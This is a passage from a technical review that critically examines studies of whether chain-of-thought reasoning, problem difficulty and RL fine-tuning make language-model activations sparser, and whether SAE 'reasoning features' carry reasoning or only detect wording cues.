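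The low accuracy also limits what the patching results can show, because even a twelvefold increase in a very small probability would rarely change the model's answer. An easier set of problems would have made it possible to test whether patching helps models solve more of them. On their own collection of simpler questions, Karki and colleagues measured accuracies of 6.8% for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 9.5% for the 410 million version and 16.8% for the 1.4 billion version.

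## Does activity become sparser whenever a model reasons step by step?

Pythia-2.8B can barely solve GSM8K problems, so it is a poor model for testing whether sparser activity accompanies successful reasoning. Other researchers have measured activity in models that reason much better, with mixed results. A chain of thought seems to lower the total number of active neurons slightly, but it raises the number in some layers on some tasks. Training that improves reasoning often makes a model rely less on its few most important connections.

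### Counting active neurons

*How Chain-of-Thought Works* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared CoT with direct answers in six Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Both prompts began with four solved examples, but those in the standard prompt showed only the answers, as in "The answer is 39." This is fairer than Chen and colleagues' comparison, in which the plain prompt contained no examples, although the CoT prompt is still longer.

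These models benefit from CoT. LLaMA3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 77.7% on GSM8K. On Coin Flip, where the model has to track whether a coin is still heads up after several people do or don't flip it, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 100%.

Yang and colleagues counted how many neurons had an output above zero at each token the model wrote, then averaged the counts over the response. In LLaMA3.1-70B, the average was generally lower when the model reasoned step by step. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it fell 3.7%, from about 820,000 to about 790,000. The model has about 2.29 million neurons, so the active share fell from about 35.7% to 34.4%.

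The pattern within the model is less uniform. CoT changed the number of active neurons most in the last third of the layers, and the changes were larger and more widespread in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smallest Llama model. In these layers, CoT reduced the number of active neurons on tasks with open answers, such as GSM8K, but increased it on tasks with fixed options, such as AQuA, Coin Flip and a set of yes-or-no questions about sports. Yang and colleagues show these changes as shades of colour, without giving their sizes.

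According to the abstract, CoT reduces neuron activation in open tasks and increases it in closed ones, but this is true only of the later layers. On AQuA, the total number of active neurons fell by about 30,000 even though the number in the later layers rose, so the earlier layers must have lost more than 30,000. Someone who measured a single layer could have found either an increase or a decrease, depending on the layer, in the same model and on the same problems.

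Yang and colleagues hypothesize that CoT prunes irrelevant activity when there are many possible answers, and amplifies the features of each option when there are only a few. But the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways (Coin Flip uses short, repetitive sentences), so a better test would be to give a model the same GSM8K problems with and without a list of options. CoT can greatly improve accuracy while more neurons are active in the later layers, as it does on Coin Flip.

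### What a zero threshold measures

The activation functions in these models (SiLU and GELU) multiply their input by a number between 0 and 1, so the output is positive exactly when the input is. Counting outputs above zero is therefore the same as counting positive inputs. An output of 0.001 counts as active, while an output of −0.2 does not.

Such a count is a poor measure of concentration. By this rule, the activations (3, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) include four active neurons and (1, 1, −0.1, −0.1) only two, so the second vector is sparser. But the largest coordinate holds nearly all the energy in the first vector and about half in the second, so the first is sparser by top-25% energy.

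These models also have gated feedforward blocks, which multiply two numbers to get each neuron's output. The formula that Yang and colleagues give for this output contains only one of those numbers, so they may have counted positive values before the multiplication. That count would ignore the other number, which also determines the output's strength.

The threshold also makes the count sensitive to small shifts. If the inputs to the activation function follow a bell curve, lowering all of them by 0.035 standard deviations would reduce the active share from 35.7% to 34.4%, the same fall as on AQuA. Yang and colleagues suggest that CoT may lead the model to activate a smaller, task-relevant subset of neurons, but a slight shift across all neurons would give the same count.

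### An earlier version with the opposite interpretation

Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) had reported in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* that CoT activates a broader set of neurons. Their paper appears to be an earlier version of the same study, with the same three lead authors, nine datasets, threshold of zero and three stages of analysis. They tested 50 problems from each dataset on three Gemma2 models and LLaMA2-13B.

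In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues measured the share of neurons that were active and their average strength. In the last 20 layers of Gemma2-9B, CoT raised the share, especially in the final layer, and lowered the average strength. They took this as a sign that CoT helps a model retrieve more of the knowledge it learned in training. In the later version, they took a lower total count as a sign of more focused processing.

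The results may differ partly because they cover different parts of the models. The final layers of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model can become more active even if total activity falls in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But the later version reports fewer active neurons in the final layers on open tasks, while the earlier one does not distinguish between open and fixed answers. The change of models or the larger sample could explain this conflict. The same researchers produced both papers, so the two are not independent evidence, and the researchers could fit either result into an account of why CoT helps.

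### A reasoning model with and without its thinking section

Many recent models write a long "thinking" section before their solution. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with this section and with it forced to be empty. For each mode, they trained an SAE with 65,536 features on hidden states from layer 13. They selected the 20 features with the highest total activation in each mode and compared how strongly those features activated on competition mathematics problems.

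| Strengths of the 20 selected features | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 9.0 | about 11.7 |
| Maximum | about 75 | about 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 19 | about 17.5 |
| Strongest feature's share of the total | 42% | 26% |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.74 | 0.57 |

If the first three rows describe the spread across the 20 features, the last two follow from them. The strengths Cheng and colleagues report for single features fit this reading. With thinking, the two strongest features have strengths of about 75 and 53, while the other 18 average only about 3. Strength is therefore more concentrated with thinking than without it.

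Cheng and colleagues call this pattern sparse, but it doesn't mean that fewer features are active. Both are Top-K SAEs that finished training with *K* = 20, so the count is 20 per token in either mode. (These are not the 20 features in the table, which are the strongest over a whole collection of text.)

Some of the unevenness could come from the SAEs. One SAE may represent a property with a single strong feature, while another splits it into several features that are active in different contexts. The property would look more diffuse in the second SAE even if the hidden states were identical. Cheng and colleagues trained the thinking SAE on 108 million tokens in batches of 1,024, and the other on 65 million tokens in batches of 128. Given the number of passes each made over its data, the other SAE received about 3.6 times as many updates, which might have affected how finely it divided its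 features.

The text also differed. The strongest feature with thinking responds to intermediate calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see", while the strongest one without thinking responds to mathematical notation. So the comparison is partly between informal working and formal solutions. Cheng and colleagues also suppressed three of the thinking features, but that experiment tests claim (2), that particular features contribute to reasoning.

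A model can also reason in its solution when its thinking section is empty. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking switched off and found that they still wrote explicit inference steps. These steps were least common on true-or-false questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones, so one would expect them most on contest problems with free answers. Cheng and colleagues may therefore have compared long, exploratory reasoning with shorter reasoning, rather than with no reasoning.

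The contrast between the modes was also weaker on harder problems by one measure. Cheng and colleagues took the 100 tokens with the strongest activations in each mode and recorded which features produced those activations. On the easiest problems, one feature produced 82 of the 100 with thinking, compared with 37 for the leading feature without thinking. On the hardest problems, a single feature produced all 100 in both modes. The easy set had 40 problems and the hard set had 503, so the change might reflect the number of available tokens as well as difficulty.

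*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found a similar contrast in attention heads. In models that let users turn thinking on or off, turning it off brought a broader set of heads into the circuit, the part of the model that the researchers identified as responsible for its response. They built each circuit from a limited number of the highest-scoring connections, so the result means that the important connections involved more heads, and total activity might have stayed the same.

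### Before and after reinforcement learning

If sparser activity accompanies better reasoning, activity might also become sparser when training improves a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model attempts many problems, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward, usually for a correct answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning fine-tuning. They estimated how much each connection between blocks mattered by calculating how the model's loss on its own solution would change if that connection were removed. They used only problems that both versions of a model solved, with solutions of similar length, so the differences can't simply reflect wrong answers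 or longer texts.

Kurtosis can show whether a few connections dominate. It is 0 for a bell curve and rises when there are more extreme values. Three of the four models had learned from attempts they generated during training, and their kurtosis fell in 27 of 30 comparisons across three datasets and several text lengths. All three exceptions were for Mistral on the shortest excerpts. For DeepSeek-Math on the longest GSM8K excerpts, kurtosis fell from 402 to 249, while the average importance of a connection rose by 13%.

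The fourth model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers from a dataset that changed much less during training. Its kurtosis also fell in every comparison, but the average importance of its connections did not rise consistently. Even the lower kurtosis values are far above 0, so a small number of connections still dominated after training. But if better reasoning simply came with more sparsity, kurtosis would have risen.

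Zhang and colleagues call the average importance "activation intensity", although it estimates connections' effect on the loss. A connection can become more important without any increase in activity if later blocks become more sensitive to it. Both versions of each model wrote out their reasoning, so the study compares better reasoning with worse rather than CoT with direct answers.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, tracked the effective rank of the hidden states in each response during reinforcement learning. The effective rank rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model, although both got better at mathematics. Incorrect responses often had a higher effective rank than correct ones. The matrix version of effective rank used here doesn't measure how sparse the activity is at each token. Response length could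 also explain some of the differences, because a longer response can cover more directions.

Counting new features does not give a clearer answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a single frozen SAE to follow a model's features through training, which avoided comparing different dictionaries. It looked for features whose association with reasoning words grew under one kind of training problem but not the others. Training on hard problems, which the original model had failed to solve in eight attempts, produced 35 such features, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. Yet training only on the hard problems led to 65.0% accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for training on all the problems. The counts show which features changed, not whether the hidden states became sparser.

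The type of training matters too. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning on written solutions added many attention heads to a model's circuits, and most of these heads remained. Reinforcement learning added only a small set, which kept changing as the reward rose and fell.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also changes fewer parameters than fine-tuning on written solutions. This is compatible with the broader use of connections that Zhang and colleagues found, because changing a few weights can make many neurons more active.

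### Why the results disagree

Claim (1), that sparsity accompanies reasoning, doesn't hold in general. Activity looks more concentrated or less widespread in some comparisons, including the one between the two prompts in Pythia. But the direction of the change varies between layers and tasks, and can depend on the measure. If CoT activates more neurons but makes each one weaker, as Yang and colleagues found in Gemma2-9B, activity becomes less sparse by a count of active neurons. Its concentration could still rise or fall, depending on which neurons weaken most.

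The choice of tokens on which to measure activity could matter as much as any of these. Chen and colleagues measured activity while the model read the prompt, and Yang and colleagues measured it while the model wrote a response. The response to the standard prompt might be only "The answer is 39", while the response with CoT includes several sentences of working.

Suppose that each token of the final phrase activates 36% of the neurons and each token of the working activates 34%, whichever prompt the model has read. A direct answer containing only the five-token final phrase would average 36%. Adding 45 tokens of working before it would lower the average to 34.2%. This drop of 1.8 percentage points is slightly larger than the one on AQuA, even though the activity for the final phrase is the same in both cases.

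Yang and colleagues could check this with the responses they already have, because both prompts lead the model to write "answer is" before its answer. They found that the model's output probabilities at that phrase were higher with CoT, but they averaged the neuron counts over the whole response. If they compared the counts at that phrase in each layer, and used a measure of concentration as well as the zero threshold, they could see whether CoT changes how the model processes the same words.

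## Why do harder problems produce sparser representations?

The comparisons between CoT and direct answers changed how the model answered the same problems. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (released in March 2026 and revised that September for NeurIPS), Jin, Yin and colleagues instead made the inputs harder and kept the way of answering the same. Harder inputs produced sparser hidden states and more wrong answers. This would be surprising if sparse activity made models reason better.

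Jin and colleagues propose that harder problems produce sparser representations because they are less familiar to the model. In their account, a model learns to spread its activity widely for the kinds of input it has mastered, and its activity stays sparser for everything else. They found that representations were sparser on harder problems in many models and tasks, at least in the final layer. The evidence for their explanation is weaker, and uncertainty about the next token could account for much of the pattern.

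### Four kinds of difficulty

Jin and colleagues measured the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole problem but has not yet generated any output. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models without asking for written reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they told the models to reply with a single letter. For mathematics, they asked only for the final answer "in the end", which left room for a written solution.

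The mathematics problems came from MATH-500, which grades problems from level 1 to level 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, top-10% energy rose with each level. In Qwen2.5-7B, the levels with sparser hidden states had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.915.

Jin and colleagues made multiple-choice questions harder by adding wrong options. They started with MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects and has ten options per question, and raised the number to 15 and then 20. For example, one question asks for the greatest negative number in a set. The answer is −4, and the added options include 4, which has the wrong sign, and −14, which is in the set but smaller. In Qwen2.5-3B, hidden states became sparser with each addition in nearly every subject, by all five sparsity measures.

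They also gave models statements that contradict what they learned in training, such as one defining an equation as the equality of nine expressions. Top-10% energy in Qwen2.5-3B was about one percentage point higher for false statements than for true ones. The *p*-value was below 10⁻²⁸, which means only that the difference is unlikely to be zero. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, showed a difference in the same direction.

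In the last test, the same question came after 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text. Longer backgrounds made the final layers sparser but hardly affected the middle ones.

These manipulations change more than difficulty. Extra options make the prompt longer, and false statements read strangely. In a smaller experiment that separates strangeness from difficulty fairly well, Jin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete the text "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" after various openings. Top-10% energy was 0.67 after a true sentence about bananas, 0.69 after a false one, and 0.82 after a random word such as "Promotion". The random word doesn't make the mango's colour much harder to work out, but it raised sparsity far more than the false sentence did.

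### Strong averages, weak correlations

The correlation of −0.915 is based on only five points, the averages for each difficulty level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.17. Any two quantities that change fairly steadily from level 1 to level 5 will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other.

Averaging can also make a weak relation look strong. Suppose top-10% energy rises by 0.01 per difficulty level, while problems within a level differ by about 0.1. With 1,000 problems at each level, the correlation between difficulty and energy would be about 0.14 across individual problems and about 0.98 across the five level averages. Only the first correlation measures how well one could guess a problem's difficulty from its hidden state.

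Jin and colleagues report correlations across individual problems for another collection, DeepMath-103K, which gives each problem a difficulty score.

| Model and layer | Correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.27 | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.09 | 0.8% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. In a sample of 10,000 problems, even a correlation of 0.03 would have a *p*-value of about 0.003, so statistical significance isn't informative here. At layer 8, harder problems instead have very slightly denser hidden states. Jin and colleagues conclude that sparsity in the middle layers is not a reliable sign of difficulty.

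Noisy labels could weaken these correlations. The difficulty scores in *DeepMath-103K* (2025) come from evaluations by language models, which its documentation lists as a possible source of bias. But a linear probe recovers these scores well. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on the last token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its average estimate was 2.7 for problems scored 3 and 9.6 for those scored 9. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.88 between a probe's estimates and human difficulty ratings on problems from American mathematics competitions.

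A probe has an advantage over a sparsity score because researchers train it on difficulty labels to find whichever direction works best. Still, the gap suggests that models represent difficulty mainly as a direction in the hidden state, and a hidden state can move along a direction without becoming more or less concentrated. This direction also seems to affect behaviour. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed hidden states towards "easier", models hallucinated less and became more accurate.

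### Familiarity and the two phases of training

To find out how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial collection of facts. Each fact links two items by a relation, and some facts follow from others by rules, just as Anna must be Clara's grandmother if Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father. Each fact was a short string of codes, and the models learned to predict the next character. The easy test used facts from the training data, and the two harder tests used facts that were not in the training data but could be deduced from it.

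Jin and colleagues found that sparsity rose and then fell during training. In the larger of the two models they followed, top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to a peak near 0.315, then fell to 0.278 while accuracy held up. They propose that the model first discards noise and settles on a small core of useful coordinates, then spreads the information more evenly over them, which makes it less dependent on any single one. They call dense activity a "learned privilege" of familiar data. An unfamiliar input doesn't engage the patterns the model has developed for familiar data, so its hidden state remains sparse.

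This account doesn't easily explain why the hidden states for all three tests became denser together between 1,500 and 2,500 training steps. If density came from mastering particular facts, it should have increased mainly for the facts in the training data. Perhaps the model was becoming familiar with this kind of text in general, but then familiarity wouldn't explain why the tests differ in density. Those differences were also small, about half a percentage point, compared with a rise and fall of about four points during training.

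Jin and colleagues support the account with a proof for a simplified model. It concerns *N*, the average absolute size of the hidden-state coordinates over all the training examples. Leaving out a small remainder, *N* changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = push from prediction errors − γ*N*

The second term comes from weight decay, a common training technique that steadily pulls parameters towards zero with strength γ. Early in training, the weights that turn hidden states into predictions are small, so the push is weak. If the push is at most *B*, then *N* must fall whenever *N* is above *B*/γ. Later, if the model keeps getting some examples wrong and the errors push those examples' active coordinates outwards, the push can outweigh the decay, and *N* must then rise.

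This doesn't explain the experiment very well, partly because *N* measures size, not concentration. (The experiment doesn't have this problem, because top-k energy also shows the two phases.) The guaranteed early fall also depends on weight decay. The guarantee disappears as γ approaches zero, because *B*/γ grows without limit, and Jin and colleagues trained their models with no weight decay.

The later rise fits the familiarity account even less well. In the proof, *N* rises because of examples that the model still gets wrong, whose coordinates grow as training adjusts the model to correct those errors. But under the familiarity account, dense activity comes from examples that the model has mastered.

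Full-scale training follows a different course, at least by a related measure. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effective rank of final-layer hidden states over many inputs in OLMo and Pythia models. The effective rank collapsed at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. As it grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mostly during the final decline. These results don't contradict the toy experiment, because effective rank over many inputs can change without any change in the sparsity of each hidden state. But they make it risky to assume that wider use of the available dimensions is a sign of robust learning.

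A more direct test of familiarity would compare problems that a model has memorised with equally difficult ones that it hasn't. MATH-500 would be suitable because, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could read the first 60% of a question and reproduce the rest for more than half of the set. If familiarity causes density, memorised level-5 problems should produce denser hidden states than other level-5 problems.

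### Uncertainty about the next token

The last hidden state is used directly to predict the next token, and harder inputs often leave more tokens plausible. With 20 options, more letters could be right than with ten, and a false statement in the prompt may favour one answer while the model's training favours another. In the hard test on artificial data, the facts follow from rules with only one or two steps, whereas those in the medium test need three or more. Jin and colleagues explain that the short rules are easy to satisfy, so several answers often fit the same question. The hard test is therefore difficult because it is ambiguous, and even a model that had learned the rules perfectly would spread its probability over several answers.

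Uncertainty could plausibly raise top-k energy through a few final-layer coordinates that have extreme values for most inputs. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models, out of several thousand coordinates. In most of the models, these coordinates favour common tokens. When the researchers set all the other coordinates of Pythia-12B to zero, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages. A model predicts a rarer token only when the combined effect of its other coordinates outweighs the effect of these few.

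A hidden state may look sparser on a harder problem because the model has little evidence for any particular token. Its ordinary coordinates might then be small, leaving the few extreme ones with a larger share of the energy, even if the model hasn't selected any features for the problem. The results for the random word fit this explanation. Compared with the true sentence about bananas, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values was 27% lower, while the share of energy in the largest 5% of coordinates rose from 57% to 76%. This could happen if many ordinary coordinates shrank and the largest ones didn't, although other changes could produce the same numbers.

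Directions that account for much of the activity may not carry much of the information, either. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions along which Pythia-2.8B's final hidden states varied most, its accuracy on a science quiz fell only from 88.4% to 88.0%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 21.9%.

Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the mathematics results. If the model starts by writing out a solution, its first token may be "To" or "Let", and the probability it assigns to that word probably has little to do with how hard the problem is. This could partly explain the weak correlations on DeepMath-103K. Lee and colleagues also found that their probe's estimate of difficulty did not consistently follow entropy, a measure of how widely a model's prediction is spread over possible tokens.

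Because of that mismatch, researchers could test the two explanations against each other by comparing easy and hard problems with equal entropy, and then problems of equal difficulty with different entropy. They could also recalculate top-k energy without the extreme coordinates. If the relation between top-k energy and difficulty then disappeared, it would have come from a few coordinates that favour common words.

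### Unfamiliar text can activate more features

Counting SAE features gives the opposite result. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typing errors, then tested it on stories with errors added. Text with one error in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct SAE features at layer 6 than the clean version. Their SAEs used a sparsity penalty, not a fixed number of active features.

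They found a similar increase in active features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, along with a loss of accuracy. When 5% of the words in MMLU questions had typing errors, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The model did worse on unfamiliar input while more features were active, as the argument from interference predicts. However, typing errors also damage the question, so the extra features may not have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

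Part of the increase could come from the method. An SAE trained on clean text may need more features to reconstruct an unusual hidden state, even if the model's processing is no more complicated. Suresh and colleagues counted distinct features over a whole passage, so the count could rise even if no single token activated more features. Misspelled words may also split into more tokens in Llama, but this can't happen in the small model, which read text one character at a time.

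The two findings are compatible because they concern different layers and different bases. The final hidden state could concentrate on a few coordinates even after earlier layers have activated many extra features. But Jin and colleagues interpret their result in terms of features, and the one measurement here that counts features shows more active features on harder problems.

### Does this contradict the hypothesis?

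Jin and colleagues describe sparsity in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their abstract, they call it an adaptive mechanism that stabilises reasoning on unfamiliar inputs, but in their account of training, it is the state a model "reverts to" when it can't sustain dense activity. Preventing sparsity should make performance on hard problems even worse if it is an adaptation, but should make little difference if it is only a symptom of unfamiliarity. They did not try this, so their results don't favour either description.

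Sparser hidden states correlate with wrong answers, which is an immediate problem for Chen and colleagues' hypothesis. A defender could reply that Jin and colleagues compared different problems, while the hypothesis is about different ways of handling the same problem. The correlation across problems and the hypothesized effect within a problem can both hold, as these invented figures show.

| | Direct answer | CoT |
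|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | Energy 0.50, accuracy 80% | Energy 0.55, accuracy 95% |
| Hard problems | Energy 0.60, accuracy 20% | Energy 0.65, accuracy 50% |

In each column, the sparser row has lower accuracy, but in each row, the sparser column has higher accuracy. The apparent relationship between sparsity and accuracy therefore depends on whether one compares rows or columns.

The studies also measured different layers. Chen and colleagues recorded hidden states at layer 2, where a model is still processing its input. The final layer mainly prepares the next token. The relation with difficulty was already reversed at layer 8 of a small Qwen model, so we can infer very little about layer 2 from a result at the final layer.

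I take this reply to be sound as far as it goes, but it leaves the hypothesis with less support.

Sparsity can't be used as a general sign that a model is reasoning well, because high sparsity may only mean that the problem is hard or the text is odd. The relevant evidence has to come from comparing the same problem under different conditions, and Jin and colleagues provide little of it. They write that CoT prompting also produces sparsity patterns, but that its effects are "noticeably less stable", which is one reason they studied answers without written reasoning. They chose the final layer partly because the pattern was clearest there. These choices are reasonable for studying difficulty, but they make the pattern look more uniform than it would across all layers and prompts.

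Context length is a further complication, because CoT makes the context longer. If length alone makes hidden states sparser, any extra sparsity in CoT compared with direct answers could come from the longer context rather than better reasoning. Jin and colleagues used much longer texts than most CoT prompts, so it is not yet known whether a few hundred extra tokens have the same effect.

Repeated attempts at one problem wouldn't settle the matter with this measure, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same whether the model goes on to answer correctly or not. Researchers would need to reword the prompt while keeping its length and difficulty the same, or measure hidden states at matching points in the model's written solutions.

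### Choosing examples by their sparsity

Jin and colleagues also used the relation between difficulty and sparsity to choose solved examples to include in a prompt. Their method, Sparsity-Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning (SG-ICL), estimates each candidate example's difficulty from the sparsity of the model's representations and selects examples whose difficulty suits the problem. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, SG-ICL reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for Auto-CoT, an earlier method that selects varied questions and has the model write the solutions.

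SG-ICL answered seven more of the 500 problems correctly than Auto-CoT. Suppose that SG-ICL alone was right on 29 problems and Auto-CoT alone was right on 22. Tossing a fair coin 51 times would give a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Showing that the method helps would require results from more models and problem sets, preferably with problems that Qwen models are unlikely to have seen in training.

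Even a large gain from SG-ICL would not show that sparsity improves reasoning. SG-ICL uses sparsity to choose which examples the model sees, and those examples could help because of their content, regardless of how they affect the sparsity of the hidden states. A useful control would select examples by their difficulty labels, or by a probe like the one Lee and colleagues trained. Because sparsity tracks difficulty only weakly across individual problems, either method might well choose better examples.

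## Do the sparse features found in reasoning text carry the reasoning?

The sparsity of a whole hidden state is a poor guide to how well a model is reasoning, but individual sparse features could still carry out part of the reasoning, as claim (2) states. The evidence depends heavily on how researchers choose the features. Features chosen because they are active in reasoning text often respond to its wording. Components chosen for their effect on the answer provide stronger evidence, and in one two-step question a few neurons seem to hold the intermediate result.

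### Choosing features by contrast

To find "reasoning features", researchers usually run a model on two collections of text, one with worked reasoning and one without, and pass the hidden states through an SAE. They treat the features that are much more active on the reasoning text as candidates. But the collections differ in wording as well as reasoning. Worked solutions often contain words like "therefore" and "wait", so a feature that only detects "wait" could separate the collections as well as a feature that helps the model check a result.

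Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, made such words their starting point. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They picked ten words that are much more common in R1's solutions than in standard ones, on the hypothesis that these words mark moments of reasoning. They then scored each of the 65,536 features in an SAE for layer 19:

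score = (share of activity near the ten words) × *H*^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. *H* ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest for features that are equally active around all ten words. Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 features with the highest scores, read examples of the text that activated them, and narrowed them down to 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

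To see what these features do, they added each one's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote, at twice the highest strength they had observed in a sample of text. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the nine best, and one that shortened the solutions, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows three of the features. The model's answer was the majority vote over four attempts.

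| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 tokens |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four more problems out of 30. The gains on MATH-500 are probably inflated, because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to select the features. They don't report in the main paper what happens when they amplify random features. They associate better performance with longer reasoning, but the feature with the largest gain made the solutions slightly shorter.

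They have better evidence that the features depend on the model and not just on the text. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model (the Llama model before its training on R1's solutions). When they continued training that SAE on the base model's hidden states for reasoning text, only 4% appeared. When they used the reasoning model's hidden states for reasoning text instead, between 51% and 60% did. So training on R1's solutions changed how the model represents this kind of text. That change could be part of how the model reasons, or part of how it learned when to write "wait".

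### Trying to break the interpretation

Ma and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in their 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, two of which used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

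For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the text, and used whichever had the largest effect. In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of candidates responded, where a response was a rise in activation of at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the other combinations, the share was 43% to 96%.

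An increase of 0.2 is small by convention. If we count only large effects, of at least 0.8, the share falls to between 23% and 66% in the main combinations and is between 1% and 8% in two older Gemma 2 models. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 in reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 in reasoning text.

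Ma and colleagues next tested the candidates that barely responded to inserted tokens, up to 20 per combination and 248 in the main experiments. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a guess about what each feature detects and two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the feature if the guess was right. It counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning text that should leave the feature inactive. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. They allowed up to ten rounds of attempts.

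None of the 248 features passed. One, in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, was active in a solution that computes 63 × 400 by multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. It was also strongly active in a passage about packing china, in which the writer wraps the plates "separately" and cushions the cups "individually". According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects language about handling parts one at a time.

### Why an SAE might favour cues

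Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this might happen. Suppose a hidden state during reasoning is

*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

where *v*₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and *g* is the rest of the reasoning signal, spread at random over *n* other directions. On average, the squared length of *g* is 1. The theorem gives the SAE ideal conditions: its dictionary contains exactly the right directions, all perpendicular to one another. It then chooses the feature strengths *z* that minimise the reconstruction error plus the penalty λ‖*z*‖₁.

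With perpendicular directions, the best solution treats each one separately. It reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets the coordinate to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2. The other signal is divided among *n* coordinates with a typical size of *b*/√*n*, which drops below λ/2 as *n* grows. The theorem states that the expected share of this signal's energy that the SAE recovers is at most

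√(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

In the table, *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the penalty removes any coordinate smaller than 0.1. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof.

| Number of directions | Typical coordinate | Upper bound on the share recovered | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

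A cue with a strength of 1 would keep 0.9 of its strength, or 81% of its energy, in every row. The cue and the distributed signal are equally strong in the hidden state, but when the distributed signal is spread over 900 directions, almost none of it reaches the feature list. A researcher who looks for features that distinguish reasoning text will find the feature for "wait".

The theorem describes what the SAE's objective favours, not which parts of the hidden state the model uses. By assumption, the distributed signal is present in the hidden state, where later layers can read it. If reasoning were spread over hundreds of directions like this, the model's representation of it would be dense, which would count against the idea that sparse representations produce reasoning.

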